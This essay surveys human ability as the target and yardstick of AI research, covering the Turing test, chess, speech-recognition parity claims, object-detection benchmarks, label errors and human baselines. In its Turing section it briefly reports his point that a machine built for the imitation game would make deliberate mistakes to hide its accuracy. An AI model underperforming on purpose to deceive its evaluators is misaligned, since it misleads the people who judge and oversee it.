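# Human ability as the target and yardstick of AI research

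## What it means to copy a human ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes one of its founders, Marvin Minsky, on machines doing things that "would require intelligence if done by men", and John McCarthy, another founder, who coined the field's name, gave a similar definition. Half a century later, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy asked whether anyone had a solid definition of intelligence that did not relate it to human intelligence, and answered, "Not yet." A researcher who wants a concrete goal therefore often starts from something people can do, such as following a conversation or picking out a cup on a table, and builds a test of whether a machine can do it too.

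Describing such work requires a few terms. The *target* is the ability that researchers try to give a machine. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The set is finite, so a claim about what a system can do in general is an extrapolation from it, as the linguist Emily Bender stresses in a critical history of the field (Bender, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The *answer key* is the set of answers that count as correct, which come from human judgement in some benchmarks and from outcomes in the world in others. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the machine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, requires developers who use a human baseline to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had.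 A *yardstick* is the standard against which somebody judges a machine's performance, whatever its builders meant it to do. A firm may care only that a translation program is cheap, but reviewers will still compare it with a human translator.

### Four roles for people

People can supply four parts of an AI goal: the idea of the task, the correct answers, the score to compare with, and the point at which researchers declare the task solved. A project may take any one of these from people without the others, and four familiar machines differ in which parts came from people.

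A pocket calculator takes almost nothing from people except the idea of calculating. "Computer" was once a job title, and Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the digital computer as a machine meant to carry out any operation that a human computer could do by following fixed rules. But arithmetic determines the right answers, and the designer's job is finished when the machine gives them. People did once check the machines. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, quotes Katherine Johnson, a human computer at NASA, recalling that colleagues had her verify a trajectory that the new electronic computer had produced. Her figures were only evidence of the right answer, so if the two had disagreed, someone would have had to find out which was wrong.

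Chess is different because the human player is also the measure of success. The mathematician Claude Shannon chose the game partly because most people think that playing it well requires thought (*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, 1950). The rules determine who wins, but not how well a program must play to be good enough. Perfect play was out of reach, since Shannon put the number of possible continuations from the opening position at about 10¹²⁰. Merely legal play was trivial, and he beat a strategy of random legal moves in four or five moves. He settled on something "comparable to that of a good human player". The standard later became the world champion, and IBM's Deep Blue met it by beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, although people had not agreed on what such a win would mean. After that, chess mattered less in arguments about intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Each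 Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025).

A face detector is a program that marks each face in a picture. People supply the idea and also the correct answers, by marking the faces in the test photographs. Only a convention among these markers determines whether a half-hidden face, or one printed on a poster in the background, counts. Yet a camera maker can do without a human baseline. It needs to know how often the detector misses a face, and it can stop work once customers will accept the error rate.

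In conversational speech recognition, people have filled all four roles at once. The usual measure is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the words that the system substitutes, drops and inserts, and N is the number of words in a reference transcript. Somebody has to write that transcript, and for spontaneous talk there is no objective truth to fall back on beyond what human transcribers heard, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out. A team at Microsoft took its human baseline from professional transcribers too (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*). The company already sent audio every week to a vendor, where one person transcribed from scratch and a second corrected the result. One week the researchers added a standard set of test recordings to the batch without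 comment. The transcribers made 5.9% errors on telephone conversations between strangers and 11.3% on calls between friends and family. The team's system made 5.8% and 11.0%, and the team announced "human parity".

IBM researchers then measured a lower human error rate on the same test sets. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they reported that their best transcriber, after quality checks, made 5.1% errors on the strangers' calls and 6.8% on the family calls. They concluded that nobody had yet reached parity on the strangers' calls and that parity on the family calls was "a distant dream". Microsoft's system had not changed in the meantime, but the human figures now came from a different person measured under more careful conditions. The original margin of a tenth of a point also looks thin, since Xiong and colleagues themselves cite earlier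 work, on another test set, in which transcribers differed from one another by 4.1 to 4.5% when they took extreme care and by 9.6% when they worked fast.

| Machine | Idea of the task | Correct answers | Score to compare with | Counts as solved when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Human arithmetic | The laws of arithmetic | None needed | The results are right |
| Chess engine | A human game | The rules of chess | Human players, later other engines | It beats the best human player |
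| Face detector | Human sight | People's markings | Optional | Users accept the error rate |
| Speech recogniser | Human listening | Human transcripts | Professional transcribers | It matches the transcribers |

A system scored against answers written by people can lose marks for being right where they were wrong. If the writer of a reference transcript misheard a mumbled word, for example, a speech recogniser that caught the word correctly would lose a mark. Chess engines don't have this problem, because checkmate does not depend on anyone's opinion, so they can go on improving past every human player.

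### The result and the method

To copy an ability can mean to get the same results as people or to get them in the same way. Shannon's work on computer chess shows the difference. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in the case that Shannon reproduced, the master examined sixteen lines of play and 44 positions. A machine that examined every possibility three moves deep for each side would have to evaluate about a billion positions. Shannon thought that wasteful and wanted the machine to explore lines more selectively. But he denied that "we should design the strategy in our own image" and proposed to fit the strategy to the computer, which was fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns. He still used human knowledge where this was easy, such as the players' rule of thumb that a queen is worth about nine pawns and a rook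 five.

McCarthy described two lines of AI research, one that imitates human psychology or physiology and one that studies the problems the world poses to anybody with goals. He placed most AI work in the second, but such work can still borrow from biology. In the auditory cortex, neighbouring neurons tend to fire together, and the Microsoft speech team changed the training of part of its system so that neighbouring units would do the same. This reduced errors by a relative 5 to 10% in some early versions, which was enough to justify keeping the change whether or not it made the system hear as people do.

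How a machine performs a task matters to a scientist who hopes to learn about minds, but someone who only needs a transcript can ignore it. McCarthy hoped to learn about minds, and chess programs disappointed him. He wrote that they had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and compared the result to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing. The philosopher Eric Dietrich and four co-authors make the point more generally: "Emulation is not explanation" (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024, *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*). They doubt that one can build a mind first and then learn from it how people work.

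### Two meanings of "human-centred"

Universities, companies and regulators now often use the phrase "human-centred AI", which has two largely unrelated senses. It can mean that a system is modelled on human abilities or that it serves human needs. For example, a face detector that performs as well as people on every photograph may end up in a street camera that passers-by don't want. Spectacles serve their wearer very well without imitating a human ability.

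Guest, a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University, found four themes under the label "human-centred AI". Two are about serving people, by supporting human skills without displacing them and by building in values such as transparency. The other two take people as the template. One uses human behaviour as the benchmark, and the other studies machines with the methods of psychology, as if they were on an equal footing with people. Guest herself proposes that AI is necessarily human-centred, because the term "AI" properly names a relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human cognitive labour. The question to ask is what this relationship does to the person. She calls it *replacement* when it is neutral and leaves the person's skill as it was, *enhancement* when it is beneficial, and *displacement* when it is harmful and erodes the skill.

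Guest classes a calculator as displacement for a child who cannot yet add, because the child uses it to avoid learning. It does no harm to an adult who already can, a case she calls enhancement in one place and replacement in another. She counts the camera as enhancement because it does part of what sight does and also keeps the image, the photographer still has to frame the shot, and owning one makes nobody's sight worse. The child's calculator and the adult's give the same answers with the same accuracy, so no benchmark score could distinguish the two cases. This seems a good reason to keep the two senses of "human-centred" separate.

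Guest goes further and asks researchers to reject benchmarks as meaningful, but this follows less readily from her argument. A word error rate may be a fair guide to how often a speech recogniser mistranscribes its users, even if it doesn't measure how the recogniser affects them. Her definition also covers the abacus and the alarm clock, so it does little to distinguish one research target from another. And she classes language models, image generators and chatbots as harmful displacement in each pairing she considers, which seems inconsistent with her method, since its verdict on the calculator depended on who was using it.

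### Early statements of the goal

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he believed "too meaningless to deserve discussion". A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y, questions them through typed messages so that he or she cannot hear their voices, and must work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best plan is probably to tell the truth. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The man's success rate at deceiving the interrogator is therefore the human baseline for the machine. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, which brings the game closer to the version most people know, where a judge tries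 to tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing was more careful about what passing would show than his reputation suggests. He raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a man does, and he called this objection very strong. He replied only that if a machine can nevertheless play the game satisfactorily, the objection need not trouble anyone. Passing would therefore count in the machine's favour, but failing would prove little, which is why McCarthy calls it a "one-sided test". Others doubt that passing counts for much either. Bender holds that the game requires only simulated conversation, and that this was clear by 1966, when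 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that kept up its side of a conversation by applying simple rules to the user's sentences. Scientific American notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 received little news coverage when it passed a Turing test in 2025.

One of Turing's sample questions shows why likeness to people is an odd target for a machine. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. Such mistakes would be a defect in a calculator. Most later projects have aimed to match human performance without copying human error.

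The proposal that gave the field its name was looser. McCarthy and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM recruited Shannon and Minsky in the summer of 1955, and McCarthy led the writing, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of McCarthy (2024). In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), the four asked for two months and ten men at Dartmouth College the following summer. They conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They expected "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems, so Guest overstates the plan by describing it as one to solve intelligence in a single season. The idea of the task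 comes from people, but the proposal has no benchmark, human score or end point for telling whether an advance had happened. Some of its topics, such as a theory of how much calculation a problem needs, do not correspond to a human ability.

Several of these pioneers had reservations about modelling machines on people. Shannon refused to copy the human method. Turing thought that a machine might perhaps be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, but that any attempt to do so would be "idiotic". Outright rejection of the goal came later, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 1991 and from Blay Whitby in 2003. Dietrich and colleagues name both as dissenters from an aim that the field had held openly since its beginnings. Their best example of someone who held that aim is Nils Nilsson, who wanted machines able to do every job that people do for pay. This history is compatible with McCarthy's remark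 that most AI work does not study people, because one can want human-level results and care very little how people get them.

Seeing looked like the easiest human ability to assign as summer work. In July 1966 the mathematician Seymour Papert circulated a plan for summer workers at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) laboratory to build "a significant part of a visual system" (Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*). The programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known objects. In July the scenes would contain only balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background. In August the programs would move on to harder surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and later to tools and cups.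 Papert chose the task partly because individuals could work on separate pieces of it, and he listed names for each piece.

Here too people supplied the idea and the names a correct program should produce, but Papert set no human score to match. Perhaps none seemed necessary, since anyone can tell a cup from a brick. But people do this without knowing how, so the programmers had to write down what they could not observe themselves doing. The plan describes a cylinder as one smooth convex face and a second face bounded by four segments, alternately straight and curved, with the opposite ones parallel. The work continued for years after the summer. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *1968–1969 Progress Report*, still described the group's computer vision research in detail, including some work that ran to February 1970.

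## Object detection as a copy of human seeing

Papert's summer workers had to write down rules for telling a cup from a brick. Later researchers mostly gave up writing such rules and instead asked people to mark the objects in thousands of photographs, then trained programs on some of the marked pictures and tested them on others. This task is called *object detection*, which means finding each object of given kinds in an image, marking where it is and naming it. Image classification only requires a program to name what a picture contains. For a photograph of two dogs, a classifier can answer "dog", but a detector must put a separate box around each animal.

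Turning this everyday ability into a scored task requires choosing the categories, collecting photographs, having people mark the objects, and scoring machines by how well they agree with the marks. Three benchmarks established this approach. PASCAL VOC ("Visual Object Classes") began in 2005 as a yearly competition, and by 2010 its organisers described it as "accepted as the benchmark for object detection" (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues (2010), in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*). The ImageNet challenge started in 2010 with classification and added detection in 2013. A group that included Microsoft researchers released COCO ("Common Objects in Context") in 2014.

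### Categories, photographs and boxes

PASCAL VOC had twenty categories: people, six kinds of animal, seven kinds of vehicle and six household things such as sofas and bottles. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into concepts and arranges them in a tree, with "whippet" under "dog". Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers picked 200 of these concepts for the detection task, mainly ones that people find easy to identify and label. They dropped hay, barbershops and ponchos, and they narrowed PASCAL's "potted plant" to "flower pot" because annotators had trouble marking potted plants consistently.

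COCO's creators wanted objects that a four-year-old would recognise. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes how they asked several children aged four to eight to name everything they could see, indoors and outdoors. The researchers combined the children's words with PASCAL's categories and a list of frequent words for visible things, which gave 272 candidates. They then voted on how common, useful and varied these were and kept 91. The first release had only 80, partly because people confused desks with dining tables and found street signs hard to label. Grass and sky were never candidates because they don't divide clearly into individual objects.

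From the start, object detection targeted only the things in a scene that have a short everyday name and that people can agree about.

Human choices also shaped the photographs. PASCAL and COCO took theirs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, so each picture shows something somebody thought worth photographing. A search for "dog" mostly returns pictures where the dog appears large and in the middle of the frame. To get messier scenes, Lin and colleagues searched for pairs such as "dog + car", and ImageNet's organisers tried queries such as "kitchenette" and "Australian zoo". The choice of pictures made a large difference to scores. A detector trained on PASCAL scored 29.6 out of 100 on PASCAL's own test and 16.9 on COCO for the same twenty categories.

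Marking the objects took the most work. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective on the competition by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, says that PASCAL's organisers had hoped to hire online workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but the boxes these workers drew around objects were not good enough. The organisers used trained annotators instead, who eventually spent about half their time checking one another's work. ImageNet did use online workers, but split the job into small tasks. One worker drew a box around a single object, a second checked that the box was tight, and a third checked whether any object of that kind still lacked a box. Each box had to enclose only the visible part of the object, because annotators would never agree on the position of hidden parts, such as a person's legs.

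For COCO, workers traced the outline of each object, and the researchers computed the boxes from the outlines. Eight workers listed the categories in every picture, and a category went on to the next stage if at least one of them listed it. Together the eight found more than any one of seven experts, who were the researchers themselves and often disagreed about whether an object was there at all. The whole effort took more than 70,000 hours of work.

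### Scoring by overlap

A machine's box will almost never match a person's box to the pixel, so the scorer needs a rule for "close enough". The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area that the two boxes cover.

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose an annotator drew a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the machine's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels to the side. The overlap is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels, and the two boxes together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. The machine's box passes under PASCAL, which required more than 0.5, but would fail at a threshold of 0.75. COCO's main score averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the box would pass the lowest four.

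The threshold also has to allow for errors by the people who drew the boxes. Russakovsky and colleagues put the average human error at about five pixels on each dimension. For an object of 10 by 10 pixels, a box that extends five pixels too far on every side measures 20 by 20, and its IoU is only 100/400 = 0.25. The ImageNet organisers therefore lowered the threshold for small objects, allowing detectors about the same error as human annotators. For an object w pixels wide and h high, the threshold was the smaller of 0.5 and wh / ((w + 10)(h + 10)), which is 0.25 for the 10 by 10 object.

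Overlap determines whether a single box is right. To score a detector over a whole test, the scorer ranks its boxes for each category by the detector's confidence and works down the list. At each point, *precision* is the share of boxes so far that are right, and *recall* is the share of all the marked objects that the detector has found. *Average precision* (AP) is the average of precision over all levels of recall. Suppose the annotators marked four dogs and the detector returned five boxes, which from most to least confident were right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision was 1 when it found the first dog, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It never found the fourth, which counts as 0, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. If a detector puts five boxes on the same dog, one counts as right and the other four as wrong. The detector's overall score is the mean AP over all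 categories, which researchers usually quote out of 100.

In 2012, PASCAL's last year, the winning detector averaged about 41 over the twenty categories at the 0.5 threshold. The highest score by any entrant in a single category was 65.0, for aeroplanes. Chairs were hardest, with a best score of 19.5, followed by potted plants with 22.8. Grounding DINO, a later detector, has scored 80 on photographs from the same collection under COCO's stricter averaging.

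### The ceiling in a human answer key

A detector can lose marks for a correct answer if the annotators' label is wrong, just as a speech recogniser can if the reference transcript is wrong. If annotators mislabel 120 of 1,000 photographs, a detector that is always right scores at most 88%, while one that reproduces all their labels, including the mistakes, scores 100%.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 50,000 validation images in ImageNet's classification test, which gives each photograph one label, and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images show objects from several categories, and 3.8% show nothing from the list of categories. Labelling errors had for years seemed a small worry for ImageNet, because the organisers had checked 1,500 pictures and found five errors.

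One check found errors in 0.3% of labels and another in 12%. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) gives the likeliest explanation for the difference. A search engine had supplied each picture in answer to a query for, say, a particular breed of terrier, and the original annotators only confirmed that the picture contained one, without knowing what the other categories were. People tend to say yes to a plausible suggestion, so a check that puts the same suggestion to somebody else will probably repeat the mistake. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in COCO's kitchen objects, where annotators' support for a category was 16.8 percentage points higher when the software had proposed it.

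If 12% of the original labels are wrong, a flawless system could score at most about 88% against them. Its actual maximum would be lower, because when a picture shows a desk with a monitor and a keyboard, the system can't know which object the label names. Yet Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had already combined three models that scored 89.0%. The one-point difference is weak evidence, because the share of wrong labels is disputed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) puts it at 11.1% using Volkov and colleagues' annotations and 15.7% using Beyer and colleagues'. The two sets of annotations disagree on 14% of images about whether the original label was right.

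Two studies give better evidence that the models had become imitators. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often an unbiased system would match the official label if it knew every correct label for a picture and picked one at random. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor and a keyboard, it would match about 30% of the time. Two of the best models of 2020 matched 71% of the time. They had evidently learned which of several correct labels the labelling procedure tended to produce. Tsipras and colleagues examined 650 pictures where most annotators thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. The models still gave the official label far more often than chance. In one category the label was "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, but people mostly noticed the military uniform.

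The models had also improved at recognising objects, not just at guessing labels, and the official score could not separate the two improvements. Beyer and colleagues showed people a model's answer beside the official label in cases where the two differed, and people on average preferred the recent models' answers. Tsipras and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more with the more accurate models.

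Wrong labels are also especially common among the images that look hardest in a benchmark. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet validation images and found 1,892 for which no classifier's answer matched the label. Of those with a clear verdict from the new annotations, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the hard cases a researcher would want. Anyone who builds a new benchmark from the pictures that machines fail on will therefore include many of the annotators' mistakes.

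### Detection in 2026

The most common labeling error in object detection datasets is a missing box. Penquitt and colleagues had people re-annotate four benchmarks: PASCAL VOC, COCO, and two sets of street scenes for driving research, KITTI and Cityscapes. At least eleven annotators judged what each object was. The number of marked objects rose 40% in COCO's validation images, from 36,781 to 51,487, and 60% in KITTI, but less than 10% in PASCAL and Cityscapes. Most of the added objects are small, half-hidden or hard to make out. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators agreed on strongly, the number of boxes missing from COCO's original labels fell from 16,219 to 2,685. Some missing boxes reflect labeling conventions, since the original annotators had deliberately grouped crowds together or marked distant parts of a street as "don't care". Expert reviewers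 estimated that the new annotations still lacked about 6% of the visible objects in COCO.

A missing box can turn a correct detection into an error. The simple 1 − e does not carry over to average precision, because the damage depends on the detector's confidence. An unmarked dog costs nothing if the detector lists it last, and lowers precision if it comes near the top. The effect on real detectors was large in places, as these average-precision scores from Penquitt and colleagues show:

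| Detector | COCO, original key | COCO, fuller key | KITTI, original key | KITTI, fuller key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

On COCO, every detector lost a few points and the ranking hardly changed, so the benchmark was a fair guide to which detector was better, even though its scores were too high. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings are largely stable, but KITTI seems to me a clear exception.

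The three detectors trained on KITTI's own annotations lost more than half of their scores under the new annotation conventions. Grounding DINO, which takes the names of the wanted objects as text and can detect categories outside a fixed list, gained ten points and moved from last place to first. The other three had learned KITTI's conventions about what to leave unmarked along with what a car looks like, and following those conventions lowered their scores.

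All the detectors in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are not the best a machine can reach in 2026. Small objects were their main weakness. On a related measure that also accounts for annotators' doubts, Grounding DINO scored 78.8 for large objects in COCO and 38.4 for small ones.

Researchers have responded to the trouble with answer keys in several ways. *Label Convergence (2024)* estimates how high a detection score can meaningfully go by scoring one annotator's boxes against another's, as if the first set came from a detector. The result can be compared directly with a detector's score, though a detector that has learned the habits of one particular key could still exceed it. Penquitt and colleagues keep the annotators' disagreement in the key. If eight of eleven annotators see a van and three see a car, the key records those proportions, and a detector does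 best when it divides its confidence in the same way. This is a sensible way to treat a blurry shape, but it changes the detector's task to predicting what people would think the object is, and a perfect imitator of people is the ideal for that task.

Volkov and colleagues ran into a more basic difficulty. They first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but the answers depended on how hard each person chose to look. Some objects were a few dozen pixels across, and people could recognise them only by zooming in and using the surroundings as clues. The team switched to objects that stand out when a person first views the picture, which makes human attention part of the definition. They also gave the annotators suggestions from AI models. In an earlier case study on difficult images, annotators had accepted or incorporated the answer of OpenAI's GPT-4o in about half of the cases where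 the two answers differed. People and models together did better than either alone, but the team acknowledges that the models may also have nudged the annotators. It is also awkward to grade models against labels that models helped to produce.

### When outcomes supply the answers

Breast screening is a detection task in which many of the correct answers eventually become known. A radiologist looks for signs of cancer in a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A biopsy can show whether suspicious tissue is cancerous, and some missed cancers are diagnosed before the next screening.

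*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is the standard practice. In the other, AI software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The trial therefore compared radiologists with AI to radiologists without it, and did not test AI alone.

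Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. These percentages are the cancers found at screening as a share of all those found at or between screenings. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. With groups of equal size, that fall alone would have raised the share from 73.8% to only about 76%, so most of the improvement must have come from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these additional cancers would presumably have caused trouble after the trial period, and others might never have harmed the woman.

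An outcome key thus has gaps too. It omits any slow-growing tumour that both groups' radiologists missed and that caused no symptoms before the next screening. It also requires pathologists to judge the biopsies, and the researchers had to wait for the later cancers to appear. But it depends less on the radiologists' opinions than a key made from their marks would, so a system can earn credit for finding cancers they overlooked.

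### What a box leaves out

A person who sees a cup can do more than draw a box around it. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius et al., 2025) reviews what psychologists mean by understanding objects and sorts it into three capabilities. *Perceptual grouping* divides the visual scene into units. *Behavioural grouping* uses expectations about how objects act, for example that they hold together when they move and continue to exist when hidden. The third capability is seeing *affordances*, the actions that an object makes possible for a particular creature. For example, a person can drink from a cup of water, but a spider could drown in it.

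Experiments suggest that these capabilities work together in people. Three-month-old infants treat two touching objects as separate when the objects move apart, but not when they are stationary and differ only in colour and texture. Adults use all of these cues. In a study by Tucker and Ellis, people pressed a left or right button to report whether a pictured object was upright or upside down. They responded faster when the object's handle pointed towards the hand they had to use, even though the handle was irrelevant to the question. Seeing the object had apparently prepared them to grasp it.

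A detection benchmark made of still photographs mainly tests the first capability, along with naming. Other benchmarks each test some of the rest. Physion tests whether models can predict if simulated objects will collide or topple, but the models that did best received the objects' positions directly from the simulator, so they never had to find the objects in an image. Rutar and colleagues object that in such cases the modellers have done the hard part for the machine. They prefer tests in which a system has to see, predict and act in one environment. In an early example, three language models controlled an agent in 40 tasks based on animal cognition experiments, and did worse than children aged six to ten on the complex tasks. Those models date from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current systems.

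Rutar and colleagues' criticism is fair against anyone who infers from a high COCO score that a machine understands objects. It is weaker against detection as a goal. A camera can focus on faces without predicting what they will do, though a kitchen robot needs to allow for a full cup spilling. The three capabilities depend on one another in people, but that doesn't show that a machine needs all of them for a given task. The programs in Rutar and colleagues' own survey divide pictures into objects quite well without predicting how the objects will behave.

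Modeling object detection on human sight also leaves out things that machines could do and people can't. Human eyes respond to a narrow band of light. A thermal camera can detect the heat of a pedestrian on an unlit road, and radar can measure the distance and speed of a car through fog. Annotators working from an ordinary photograph can't draw a box around a pedestrian hidden in the dark part of the picture. If a detector with a thermal camera reported that pedestrian, the detection would count as a false alarm. A fair test of the detector would need labels from another source, such as a record of where the pedestrians were.

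## How human-level performance is measured

To call a machine human-level, researchers must test people as well as the machine, and the outcome depends on whom they test and how. An object detector's score on COCO, for example, can be computed without testing a person, so it does not show how well a person would do.

Readers can't tell what a "human-level" program has matched unless they know who was tested, under what conditions, and how the scores were compared. If a company says its program recognises birds in photographs at human level, it might have tested ornithologists or passers-by, and the passers-by might have had a week's practice or none. They might have had ten seconds per photograph or unlimited time, with or without a field guide, and received a flat fee or a bonus for each right answer. They might have seen the same photographs as the program or an easier selection. The program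 might have beaten the group's average, its best member or some percentage of its members.

The right people to test, and the right conditions to test them under, depend on the purpose. A birdwatching app should be compared with what its user could do alone, so passers-by are a sensible comparison group. A conservation agency that wants to replace its surveyors needs to know how well they do with their field guides and at their usual pace.

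### One annotator as the human standard

The best-known claim of human-level machine vision concerns ImageNet's classification test, in which a program assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. The organisers let programs name five categories per photograph and counted an error only if none matched the label. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people under the same rule. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the Google network that won the 2014 classification contest, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. The second person practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and got about 12% wrong.

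The two people's scores differed by about seven percentage points, while the first person's and GoogLeNet's differed by less than two. Yet *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first person's score became ImageNet's widely publicised human baseline.

In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% in a paper whose title included the words "surpassing human-level performance". They were comparing their network's error rate on the full test set with that of one person, who had practised on 500 images and was then tested on a sample of 1,500. The person's error rate was 5.1%, or about 76 mistakes. A different sample of 1,500 images could easily have moved that figure by a percentage point in either direction, and the network's lead was only 0.16 points. The researchers were more careful in the text,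 where they warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

The five-guess rule also made some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so anyone who recognises a turtle can guess all five and be certain of a correct answer.

### The retest of 2020

Shankar and colleagues at Berkeley and Google spent about a year on a more careful comparison. They allowed one guess per image but accepted any correct answer. They built a *multi-label key*, which lists all the categories that count as correct for each image. An African elephant with visible tusks, for example, counts as both "African elephant" and "tusker". To make the key, three of the researchers reviewed the 182,597 distinct answers that 72 existing models had given for 40,683 images and judged each one right or wrong. About 18% of the ImageNet pictures they checked had more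 than one correct label. The median model scored 8.9 points higher with the new key than with the single official label, but 7.4 points lower than under the rule of five guesses.

Five of the researchers acted as the human labellers, because it was hard to persuade anybody else to learn 1,000 categories. They practised on 3,000 images, with special drills that gave immediate feedback on dogs, insects and monkeys. They consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience about the hardest breeds and wrote a 400-page labelling guide. During the test they could use the guide and 100 example pictures from each category, compared with 13 for the annotators of the first human baseline. They had four weeks, and the median labeller spent 36 hours on the task. Some images took a couple of seconds and others up to 40 minutes.

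The test contained 2,000 images. Half came from ImageNet's original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set whose makers had closely followed the original procedure for collecting and labelling pictures. The second half tests whether a score carries over to fresh pictures of the same kind. These are the percentages correct under the multi-label key:

| Participant | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
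|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Best model | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

Whether the best model was human-level on the original images depends on which statistic is used. It scored 95.5%, slightly above the five labellers' average of 95.2%. But it beat only two of them, and the best, labeller E, was 1.8 points ahead of it. On ImageNetV2 all five labellers beat the model, so it was below human level by either comparison.

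On ImageNetV2, every person scored within about one point of their result on the original ImageNet images, so the new images were evidently no harder for people. The models lost roughly 5 to 8 points. Extra training data did not prevent this drop, since the best model had trained on a billion Instagram photographs and still lost 5.9 points.

People made most of their mistakes on animals. All five labellers got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, labeller C scored above 99% on both sets, about 4 and 11 points ahead of the best model. The 27 images that all 72 models got wrong included one of a cup and one of a nail. ImageNet has 118 dog categories, so comparing people and models across all categories partly measures knowledge of dog breeds, which few people have but a network can learn from its training images.

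The retest has its own weakness, because the people who took it also wrote the answer key. Shankar and colleagues took precautions. The three who had judged the models' answers stayed away from the images for six months, and the other two had never seen them. When all five later reviewed the test answers, theirs were mixed with the models', and they could not look up which were their own. But the five had trained together and discussed the boundaries between categories. If they had settled on a shared view of the difference between a lakeshore and a seashore, answers that followed that view would be marked correct. This probably matters little for cups and nails, where the gap between people and models was largest.

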